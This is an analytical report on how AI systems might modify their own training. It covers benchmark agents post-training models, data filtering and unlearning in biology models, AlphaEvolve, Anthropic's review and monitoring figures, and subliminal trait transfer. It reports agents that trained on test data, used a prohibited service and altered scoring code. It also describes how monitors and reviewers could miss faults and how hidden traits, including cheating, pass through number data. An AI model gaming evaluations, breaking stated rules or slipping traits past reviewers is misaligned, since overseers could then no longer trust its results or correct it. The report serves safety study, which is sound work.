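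It's less clear that the stronger agents succeeded because they knew more about machine learning. All the agents could look up standard training methods on the web, and all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and always after fine-tuning.

One of Opus 4.5's runs shows the skill involved, which was mostly planning and debugging. The agent set out to train Gemma-3-4B to solve programming problems and started a job with 203,178 examples. The job was 38% done after nearly six hours, then hit a time limit. The agent noticed that it had less than four hours left, cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a working model that solved 28.7% of the problems. It found that a missing configuration file had stopped the test from running, trained once more on 30,000 examples, and finished at 37.3%.

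The scaffold can also affect a model's score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. For Opus 4.5, switching between Claude Code and OpenCode made almost no difference. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores on the benchmark by organising the agent's work, for instance by keeping a record of which data had helped. It proposes also training the skill into the agent's weights, using records of many practice tasks.

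Persistence probably explains some of the rest. Many agents stopped well before the ten hours were up, and Opus 4.5 gained little after the fifth hour. The limit on computing power therefore held back fewer agents than one might expect, though we can infer little from this about the limits on a whole laboratory.

PostTrainBench gives agents roughly the same access, but the agents differ in general competence, and knowledge of machine learning is only one part of that competence. Researchers could isolate the effect of that knowledge by using the same agent and scaffold throughout and varying only what the agent knows or can read about training models.

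### Rule-breaking

Some agents raised their scores by breaking the rules. They trained models on test questions or close copies of them, and one agent submitted a finished model that other people had trained. Another agent used a paid AI service for a purpose the instructions prohibited, hours after acknowledging the prohibition. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was probably no longer in the text the agent could see. In an earlier version of the benchmark, an agent altered the scoring software.

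The checking model flagged 23 cases of contaminated training data across five of the later agents. Twelve came from 84 runs of Opus 4.6, the top scorer. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but their evidence is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no violations. The checking model can miss contamination or flag clean data, so these counts are estimates.

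### Data, scaffold and weights in one system

SEAL's model supplied training data, and PostTrainBench's agents trained a different model from the one they ran on. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats one system's data, scaffold and model as three writable parts, each changed by a separate component. One component turns the system's experience into checked training records, another edits the scaffold, and the third changes the model through limited training runs. No component can write to another's part, and the evaluator is outside all three. A scheduler decides which component acts next.

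This arrangement allows an improvement to move from the scaffold into the weights. The system might add an instruction that helps it solve a type of problem, collect its successful solutions, train on them, and then delete the instruction. If the weights were frozen, the system could still do the first two steps, and the stored solutions could be used if someone later allowed training.

Tan and colleagues tested the system on programming and on science questions with fixed answers. In their survey of 45 self-improving systems, 69% relied on targets that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Much scientific work has no such target, which makes it harder to measure whether a change to a system's weights has made it better at science.

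### Three permissions in training

"Access to training" can mean permission to propose data, to start a training run, or to decide whether the result is kept. The systems above had different combinations of these permissions.

| System | Propose data | Start a training run | Decide whether to keep the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Yes, and some settings | No, the researchers' software ran every job | No, a fixed rule used the test results |
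| PostTrainBench agents | Yes, from the web or their own writing | Yes, within ten hours | In part: they chose which model to submit, but the researchers scored it |
| MetaRSI | Yes | Yes, within set limits | No, the evaluator is outside the parts the system can write to |

Permission to propose training data is the hardest to withhold from a system whose job is to write, because anything it writes could become training data. People may reuse its answers for training even if it has no formal role there. In online training, its answers also feed into its own updates, so removing write access does not remove all of its influence.

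An engineer can check whether a system has permission to start a training run, but that permission matters little if a program automatically trains on every proposal the system makes. SEAL's model never had permission to start a run, yet the researchers' software carried out 750 trial runs per round on data the model wrote.

Much of the improvement in SEAL came from selecting which notes the model learned from. With one passage at a time, the model's unselected notes raised accuracy by 6.2 points over training on the passage alone, and learning from the best notes added another 7.3. The researchers' questions and answers determined which notes were best. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that future models could write their own questions, so that the method would work on documents without them. A model would then help decide how it is updated. The violations in PostTrainBench are a reason for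 some caution, because agents that could propose data and run training sometimes produced higher scores without a better model, and it took a separate check to catch them.

Tan and colleagues define several of the controlling roles in their system by what each may read and write, so a person can fill those roles instead of a model. In SEAL, a person could not realistically review 750 trial runs in the six hours a round takes. But each round produces only one lasting update to the weights, and a person could review that update before anyone uses the new model.

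## Withholding knowledge by data filtering and unlearning

Developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge can keep the relevant text out of its training data (data filtering) or alter the trained model's weights until the knowledge no longer shows (unlearning). Most of the detailed evidence on both methods comes from biology, because AI developers worry about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The results still matter for self-modification, since they show how long a gap in a model's knowledge lasts once someone can retrain the model or give it the missing text.

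### Filtering a language model's training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch. The models shared the same design, and each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. They differed in whether, and how strictly, the text had been filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

The filter flagged every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of relevant scientific papers. The strong version discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents. The weak version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the final stage of training it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and discarded only those the classifier rejected. The classifier had been trained to tell threat-related papers from ordinary biology.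 Filtering added less than 1% to the computation that training required.

O'Brien's team measured the effect with biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the test has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

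A model can easily beat chance on the biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien's team therefore dropped the 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also used a second format, in which the four answers are not shown together and each is scored separately by how likely the model rates it.

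| Filter | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, answers scored separately | MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The strong filter reduced the model's accuracy to chance when the software scored each answer separately. In the multiple-choice format, it removed only about two fifths of the model's lead over chance, though some of the remaining lead may reflect skill at multiple choice rather than knowledge of biology. The filter hardly changed the model's general knowledge.

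O'Brien's team trained their models only until they reached 50% on the full biology test, so there wasn't much knowledge to remove. The keyword list was also crude. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. Losing those unrelated documents did not seem to harm the models, at least on these tests.

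O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology by adding papers rewritten to contain wrong facts to the last stage of training. This worked no better than the filter alone, and further training on such papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even incorrect papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Why unlearning wears off

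Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, RMU, along with their test. RMU trains a finished model a little further, so that hazardous text produces scrambled hidden states while ordinary text produces nearly the same ones as before. Circuit breaking, a later method that O'Brien's team compared with their filter, works similarly. It adds a small set of extra weights that turn the hidden states for harmful text away from their original direction.

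Circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well in ordinary use, but not after O'Brien's team trained the models further. The team first used Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores on threat-related biology stayed the same, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia text is very unlikely to have taught the models specialist virology, so the circuit-broken models must still have had that knowledge in their weights, and even unrelated training was enough to disrupt whatever was hiding it.

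Other tests of unlearning fit this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards last and found that several hundred steps of further training, sometimes far fewer, could consistently undo them. A model that had really lost a body of knowledge should need about as much training to regain it as a model that never had it.

### How long the filter lasted

O'Brien's team then trained the filtered models on the threat-related papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report substantial resistance up to that point, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training provided.

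Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, are less impressed. They treat 10,000 steps as the most anyone would need to recover the lost knowledge, and they put the cost of such a run at less than $100. But O'Brien's runs ended at 10,000 steps, so that figure covers only the longest run tried, and recovering the knowledge might cost more.

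O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is few in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run several thousand more. They expect the training material to be harder to get, since Li's team spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and papers. A filter may therefore last much longer on a subject with few good texts than on one whose texts anyone can download.

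### When the missing text is in the prompt

A model can also use knowledge that was never in its weights. O'Brien's team took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when they had the abstract.

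Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how a model processes text on the subject, whatever its source. Models with both data filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. None of the models resisted the combination of further training and a supplied abstract.

This test was easy by design. Claude was instructed to write questions that a non-expert would find trivial after reading the abstract. So the results show that the filtered models could look something up, but not that they could use a whole field of knowledge they had never studied.

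O'Brien and colleagues note that a model which needs a search tool to find dangerous facts may add little to the danger, since a person could use the same tool. This reasoning doesn't apply to self-modification, because the system would apply what it found to itself, and no person would need to read it.

They also see an advantage for developers who keep their weights private. Such a developer could put sensitive material in a database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. The model's access to this material would then depend on a list of permissions, which is easier to check than the contents of its weights. A scientific assistant that searches the literature would need the same kind of limits on its search tool, or filtering its training data would achieve little.

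### Evo 2, a genome model with a gap

Biologists have used data filtering on a working scientific tool. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from organisms of every kind. It predicts the next letter much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from the training data, then released the weights for anyone to download.

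Excluding the viruses did leave a gap in Evo 2's knowledge. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, the model returned only random DNA when someone asked it for the excluded viruses. It was also bad at predicting which mutations in them would be harmful.

Researchers usually score such predictions by rank correlation. Laboratory measurements put $n$ mutations in order, the model puts the same mutations in order, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of mutation $i$:

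$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If the model ranks four mutations correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the squared differences add up to 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. A ranking unrelated to the measurements gives a value near zero. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on 16 sets of measurements from human viruses. Its average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.034.

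Wei's team then trained the model further on viral genomes. In one test, they left out a single species but included its close relatives. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours on one H100 graphics processor, the model predicted the missing species' DNA about as well as DNA of a kind in its original training data. The results were much weaker when they left out a whole genus, the next larger grouping. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty about the missing genus by about a fifth. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

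Predictions about mutations also improved. After 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 hours on an H100, the average correlation had risen from 0.034 to 0.164. Wei and colleagues point out that this is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers hadn't filtered out these viruses. But Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 does relatively poorly on viral proteins, and Wei's team call the correlation modest and not readily exploitable.

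Before any further training of Evo 2, Wei's team fitted a simple formula to its hidden states, using a small share of the laboratory measurements, and got a correlation of 0.159. They conclude that the model had picked up relevant knowledge despite the filter. But the same procedure on Llama, a language model that had never trained on DNA sequences, reached about 0.10. A good part of Evo 2's score therefore seems to come from the measurements used to fit the formula, and the rest from what the model had learned.

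### The same model with and without the filter

Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it's hard to say how much the filter removed or how much of that came back. Maiwald's team, based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, avoided this problem by training some models with viral proteins in the data and some without. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

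Filtering hurt the larger models more. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the filtered one. On proteins that don't come from viruses, the two versions improved by the same amount. At 3 billion weights, the filtered model's correlation on viral mutations was 0.124 lower than the unfiltered model's. The effect was uneven, and Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss for only one family of viruses. They also trained each model only once.

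In the model with 650 million weights, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, had nearly two thirds of the effect of removing all viral proteins and everything closely resembling them.

After further training on the missing proteins, the filtered models matched the unfiltered ones at every size. The largest model needed less than 0.5% as much data as the original training and 12 to 20 hours on an H100, which Maiwald and colleagues estimate would cost $47 to $79.

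Larger models do need more computation for recovery. A model with 3 billion weights is 20 times the size of one with 150 million, but recovery took 30 to 80 times as much computation. Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Earlier work on language models found that the share of the original training needed for recovery does not grow in this way, so it's uncertain how far the trend extends.

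| Restriction | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with safeguards added after training | Several hundred steps or fewer | Knowledge restored |
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion weights | 10,000 steps, about 8.5 hours on an H200 processor | Substantial resistance up to this point |
| Evo 2, a missing species with close relatives in the new data | 50 steps, 0.72 H100 hours | As predictable as ordinary DNA |
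| Evo 2, effects of mutations in human viruses | 2,000 steps, 28.9 H100 hours | Correlation up from 0.034 to 0.164 |
| Filtered protein model, 3 billion weights | 12–20 H100 hours | Level with the unfiltered model |

Everything in this table required write access to a copy of the weights. So a developer gives outsiders the means to fill the gap only by releasing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues accordingly recommend controlling access to the models or to the missing data, in addition to filtering.

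A system with permission to train models could do the same to itself. The agents in PostTrainBench had web access and ten hours on one H100 for each task, about as much computing time as the longest attack by O'Brien's team took. If an agent with those permissions could also access its own weights, and the model was small enough to train on one processor, filtering its training data would restrict it only temporarily.

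### Recovery by inference

A model may also work out a missing fact from the facts that remain. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on statements about an unnamed city, each giving only the city's distance from a known city. No single statement identifies the city, but distances from three known places are normally enough to locate it. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning or seeing the statements again. The method was unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

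A filter for the word "Paris" would have let through every one of those statements. A filter that catches them is difficult to design, because the information is in the relationships between the documents.

The biological experiments suggest when this kind of recovery works. Evo 2 could fill in a missing species from its close relatives but got little from more distant ones. Maiwald's team likewise found that removing only some families of viruses caused a loss mostly limited to those families, and that a model didn't readily learn about one family from the others.

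They also trained a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model, measured before the unfiltered model received the same training. On a separate set of viral measurements, the filtered model closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead, so the allowed data replaced part of what the filter had removed.

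How much a model can infer about missing data depends on how closely the remaining data are related to it. Viruses in different families have evolved separately for a very long time, so a model can infer rather little about one from data on another. Machine learning is much more closely related to its neighboring subjects, such as the calculus and statistics that STEM AI would have kept.

### Filtering out machine learning

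A search found no experiments that remove machine learning, or AI research more generally, from a model's training data. The biology results are the closest evidence, but they only partly apply to AI research.

If further training and supplied documents can make up for virology missing from a model's training data, there's no obvious reason why they couldn't do the same for missing papers on neural networks. It would probably be easier. O'Brien and colleagues rely on good threat-related texts being scarce and expensive, but anyone can download machine learning textbooks, papers and working code for free.

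It's less clear that the filter would work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Machine learning seems to lie between the two. The details of a particular training method may appear in only a few hundred papers, but its underlying ideas also appear in economics, physics and much ordinary software. A list of machine learning terms would have to include "model", "training", "weights" and "loss", and a filter that discarded every document containing two of them would remove much of what a scientific assistant needs. Even in biology, where the technical terms are rarer, most of the web pages and papers flagged in one test were false alarms.

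Even a filter that worked would leave in place the general skills that Fan's and SEAL's models relied on. A model with enough computing power could also recover some of the missing facts by trial and error, so limiting its access to computing power helps keep those facts from it.

Ignorance of machine learning might last longer than ignorance of virology, because restoring the missing knowledge requires knowing how to train a model. An outsider who retrains a biology model already has that skill, but a system ignorant of machine learning would lack the skill it needed to retrain itself. This could give real protection against self-modification by a system that works alone. It gives very little if the system can search the web, or if an engineer has left a training script with instructions on the same machine.

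For developers who want some users to have the knowledge, Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that confine what a model learns about a chosen subject to a small set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights from one copy of the model and keep them in another, which might go to a few trusted researchers. Whether knowledge of machine learning can be confined this way is as uncertain as whether a filter can find it in the training data.

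A direct experiment would be expensive. Developers would have to train two models that differed only in their training data about machine learning, give both the same tools, and compare how well they improved a model. O'Brien's team trained all their models under a computing contract worth $476,000, but those models scored about 45% on MMLU and couldn't have done AI research with or without the filter. To learn anything about self-improvement, researchers would have to train two models from scratch that were about as capable as the agents in PostTrainBench, and few organisations outside the large AI companies could pay for that.

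## Research results that people carry into the training of AI systems

A developer who can't keep a scientific assistant ignorant of machine learning may instead withhold the permissions it needs to start a training run, which the agents in PostTrainBench had. People can still use the assistant's results to train the next model. Drexler, who regards research as the direct path to improvement, would expect much of the progress to happen this way.

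### From AlphaEvolve to Gemini's training code

One such result involves AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving computer programs. It combines two of the company's language models, the fast Gemini Flash and the stronger Gemini Pro, with an automatic test (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). People supply a program, mark the parts that may change and write the test. The models propose new versions of those parts. The software runs and scores each version, and keeps the promising ones in a database for the models to build on.

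One of these programs was part of the code that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying large matrices, which Google does on its own processors, called TPUs. A large matrix doesn't fit into a processor's fastest memory, so a small program called a kernel cuts it into tiles and multiplies the tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and many details of the chip. Google's experts had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve's task was to find a rule that made the kernel faster.

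The language models wrote candidate rules as code, and the software timed each one on real TPUs. The tests used matrix shapes from the kernel's existing users. AlphaEvolve used half of the shapes in its search, and the researchers kept the other half to check that the winning rule also did well on new shapes. A rule could only choose tile sizes and couldn't change the arithmetic, so a bad one might slow the multiplication but wouldn't make the result wrong. Google then deployed the winning rule in production, where it was used in Gemini's training.

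Google DeepMind reports that the kernel became 23% faster and that Gemini's training time fell by 1%. If the kernel had taken up a share $f$ of the training time, then

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.01, \qquad \text{so } f \approx 0.05$$

The kernel therefore accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast one would have saved no more than that. One percent of a three-month training run is a little less than a day. Finding the rule took days of automatic experiments. Google estimated that experts would have needed weeks, or several months by another of its estimates.

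*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) notes that the system sped up the training of the model that underpins it. AlphaEvolve thus helped to train its own successor, although people decided what went into the training code. Withholding write access from the system only meant that a person had to install the new rule.

AlphaEvolve could also run its proposals on TPUs and time them, and this access probably mattered more. Without those timings, Google would have received only guesses, as when GPT-5.5 rewrote instructions without testing them. The result is also weak evidence of recursive improvement, because training a model 1% faster doesn't by itself make it better at finding the next saving.

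### What people checked

Google mentions no step between the automatic tests and the kernel's deployment, but people's role is clearer in other AlphaEvolve results. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

Another result, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, is short enough to print. Suppose a job would take up a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory. The machine's score is then

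$$s = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the job goes to the suitable machine with the highest score, other things being equal. A machine on which the job would use half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would use a quarter of the processor capacity and three quarters of the memory scores about −4.3, so the rule favours machines that the job fills evenly. According to Google DeepMind, it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

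An engineer can work through examples like these and predict what the rule will do before installing it. Google DeepMind lists this readability among the advantages of getting a result as code. If AlphaEvolve had returned a neural network that did the same job, a reviewer would have had little except its score to judge it by.

People also control the process before and between runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal states. A single large run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. In a typical project, the researchers first designed the test and did a small run. They then worked out why held-out measurements lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising, and started a larger run. Much of the human work was therefore finding out when a high score didn't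 mean a good result, which someone who saw only the final score would have missed.

A year after the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure and listed outside customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran models of the forces between atoms roughly four times faster. These figures come from the company selling the product, but they suggest that AlphaEvolve's results now reach training code at several companies, including some that bought it for scientific work.

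### What Anthropic's percentages count

At Anthropic, AI systems contribute far more changes and have more permissions. Claude agents can run code and sometimes work directly on the company's computing cluster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix.

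The article also explains that Anthropic's figure of over 80% for May is the share of merged lines of code that its software can attribute to Claude. Merging a change adds it to the shared code that the company uses, so merging is the step from proposal to write access for an AI-written change. Anthropic considers the figure cautious because the software misses some of Claude's lines and because other programs, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

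The percentage of Anthropic's code written by AI depends a good deal on what one counts. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in January that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90%.

A count of lines also leaves out who decided what the code should do. An engineer may have specified a change almost completely before Claude typed it. In September Anthropic published a second measure meant to capture this, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person in the loop.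 At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured was at AL5.

Anthropic notes in its September post that its own models made the ratings, which were based on Slack messages and other internal records. Such records may be a poor guide to supervision, since a researcher who reads a result carefully and agrees with it might leave no trace. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which might let them rate a sample independently. For now,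 outsiders have little to compare the figures with. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Neither percentage measures how fast the models are improving. Anthropic's September system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent had reported producing about four times as much as without AI, though the company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. AI can evidently write most of a company's code without speeding up its research in proportion, perhaps partly because other steps, including human review, haven't become faster.

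### When review is a real restriction

If a person must approve every change to the training code, the reviewer controls the system's write access. How much this restricts the system depends on how often the reviewer would notice a bad change and refuse it. The common worry is that after seeing hundreds of good changes in a row, with more still arriving, reviewers pay less attention to each one and end up approving changes without properly checking them.

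Anthropic's figures make the worry easy to understand. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If reviewing a line takes as long as it did before, each engineer's code now needs eight times as many hours of review. Let $N$ be the number of changes, $q$ the share that are faulty and $c$ the share of faulty ones that reviewers catch. The number of faulty changes that get through is

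$$F = N q (1 - c)$$

Suppose that 2% of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones, so eight get through. With 8,000 changes of the same quality, 64 get through, and reviewers would have to catch 95% to bring the number back to eight. If they hurry and catch only 30%, 112 get through. The other way to keep $F$ low is to make the changes more reliable, which lowers $q$.

There is some evidence that people at Anthropic still read the code. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, which it wouldn't be if reviewers approved everything on sight. But a bottleneck also gives the company a reason to spend less time on review or to automate it.

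Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they can merge. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. This is the closest thing to a measured catch rate in the article, but it is weak evidence about human reviewers. The sample contains only bugs that had reached users, so it leaves out everything the earlier checks caught. The bugs were also accidental ones in a chat service, and a reviewer who is good at finding those may not notice a subtle change to how a model learns.

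Another of Anthropic's trends is ambiguous. Staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, and by May 2026 its success rate on the most open-ended tasks had risen 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Both better work by Claude and less attentive supervision would produce this trend, because a session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that Claude clearly did the task without needing correction.

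Anthropic's researchers seem to retain some ability to judge Claude's ideas. Anthropic took 129 real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked models to suggest the next step. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's in 64% of cases. In 127 sessions where the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A reviewer with good judgement would therefore still have reason to reject many suggestions.

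Almost no one could review what the agents do between merges. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system looks for problems afterwards. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

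The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses most of their harmful attempts. To find out which, a company would have to plant known faults among the agents' changes and count how many the reviewers and monitors catch. Anthropic's article reports neither such a test of its human reviewers nor how often they reject Claude's changes. Without numbers like these, nobody outside the company can tell how much its reviewers restrict the agents.

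Review worked in the favourable case of AlphaEvolve because a person could read the rule, it was tested on held-out shapes, and at worst it could waste time. An AI system's results can also enter training as data, where a reviewer may miss a problem because it isn't visible in the data.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B.

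Researchers told a "teacher" model in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, until they had 10,000. They fine-tuned a "student" on these answers. The student was a fresh copy of the same model that never saw that prompt. They then asked the student about its favourite animal with 50 different questions, 100 times each. The result depended on the system prompt, a short instruction that comes before each question. When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned it rose from 8.9% to up to 50.4% with Qwen's standard system prompt, and to up to 97.9% with one that called the model ChatGPT. In both cases, the student had the same system prompt in training and in the test.

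Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the starting weights that the teacher and student share. A toy model illustrates this with two weights that both start at 0. The model's answer to number questions is $w_1 + w_2$, and its liking for wolves is $w_2$. Training the teacher to like wolves raises $w_2$ to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to give that answer, gradient descent raises both weights to 0.5, because both affect the answer equally. The student has acquired half the teacher's liking for wolves from data about numbers. If the student's liking for wolves were instead $w_1 - w_2$, the same training would leave it at 0.

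This argument doesn't apply directly to the wolf experiment, where the teacher had a special prompt and unchanged weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that helps connect the two by showing that such a prompt has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's hidden states, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

### How robust the effect is

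Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Only the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ change. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and at $r = 1$ it has the same form as the rank-one edit that Fan's 27B model made. With Qwen's standard system prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. In the Qwen experiments, the preference disappeared when training could change all the weights, and largely disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. With no system prompt, the rank-32 rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

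Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, partly disagree, because they did get transfer when all the weights could change, in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. They also tested how closely teacher and student have to match. They compared every student trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

| What differed between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
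|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of the original training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Starting weights and order of the data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Size (160 or 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Model family (Pythia or OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models. The last column leaves out the runs in which the student did not beat the controls, so the typical gain over all runs was even smaller. A few unmatched pairs did much better than the median, and one student with different starting weights and a different order of data gained 61.1 points.

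These results contradict *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights, but they confirm that a close match between the two makes the effect much stronger. In OLMo models, though, sharing the starting weights mattered no more than sharing the training text, so the toy model above is at best part of the explanation.

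It's also unclear what in the numbers carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes evidence that the effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. If training ignores those positions, most of the effect disappears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

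The same method can transfer more worrying traits than a liking for wolves. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model learned from number sequences to switch to French after a female name. Another student, Qwen3.6-27B, learned from 100,000 number sequences to cheat in a chess game that it played as an agent. Its training data also included the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. The signal is weaker without these probabilities. A student needed 90,000 sequences to learn the French habit with them and 4.5 million without them.

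### Reusing a restricted system's answers

A laboratory might collect its AI research assistant's best answers, have chemists check them, and fine-tune the next version on them. If that version starts from the same weights as the assistant, the conditions are close to those in which transfer was strongest. Even if the chemists confirm that every answer is correct, the training could pass on a habit that none of the answers shows.

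A teacher model needs neither write access nor knowledge of machine learning to pass on a trait this way. Nothing in the experiments depends on the teacher understanding what its outputs will do. This isn't quite self-modification, because the teacher designs nothing, and the student comes to resemble the teacher without necessarily getting better at any task. The danger is more that a fault survives from one version to the next. If an assistant has learned to exploit flawed tests, its successors could inherit the habit even after the developers have deleted every example of it.

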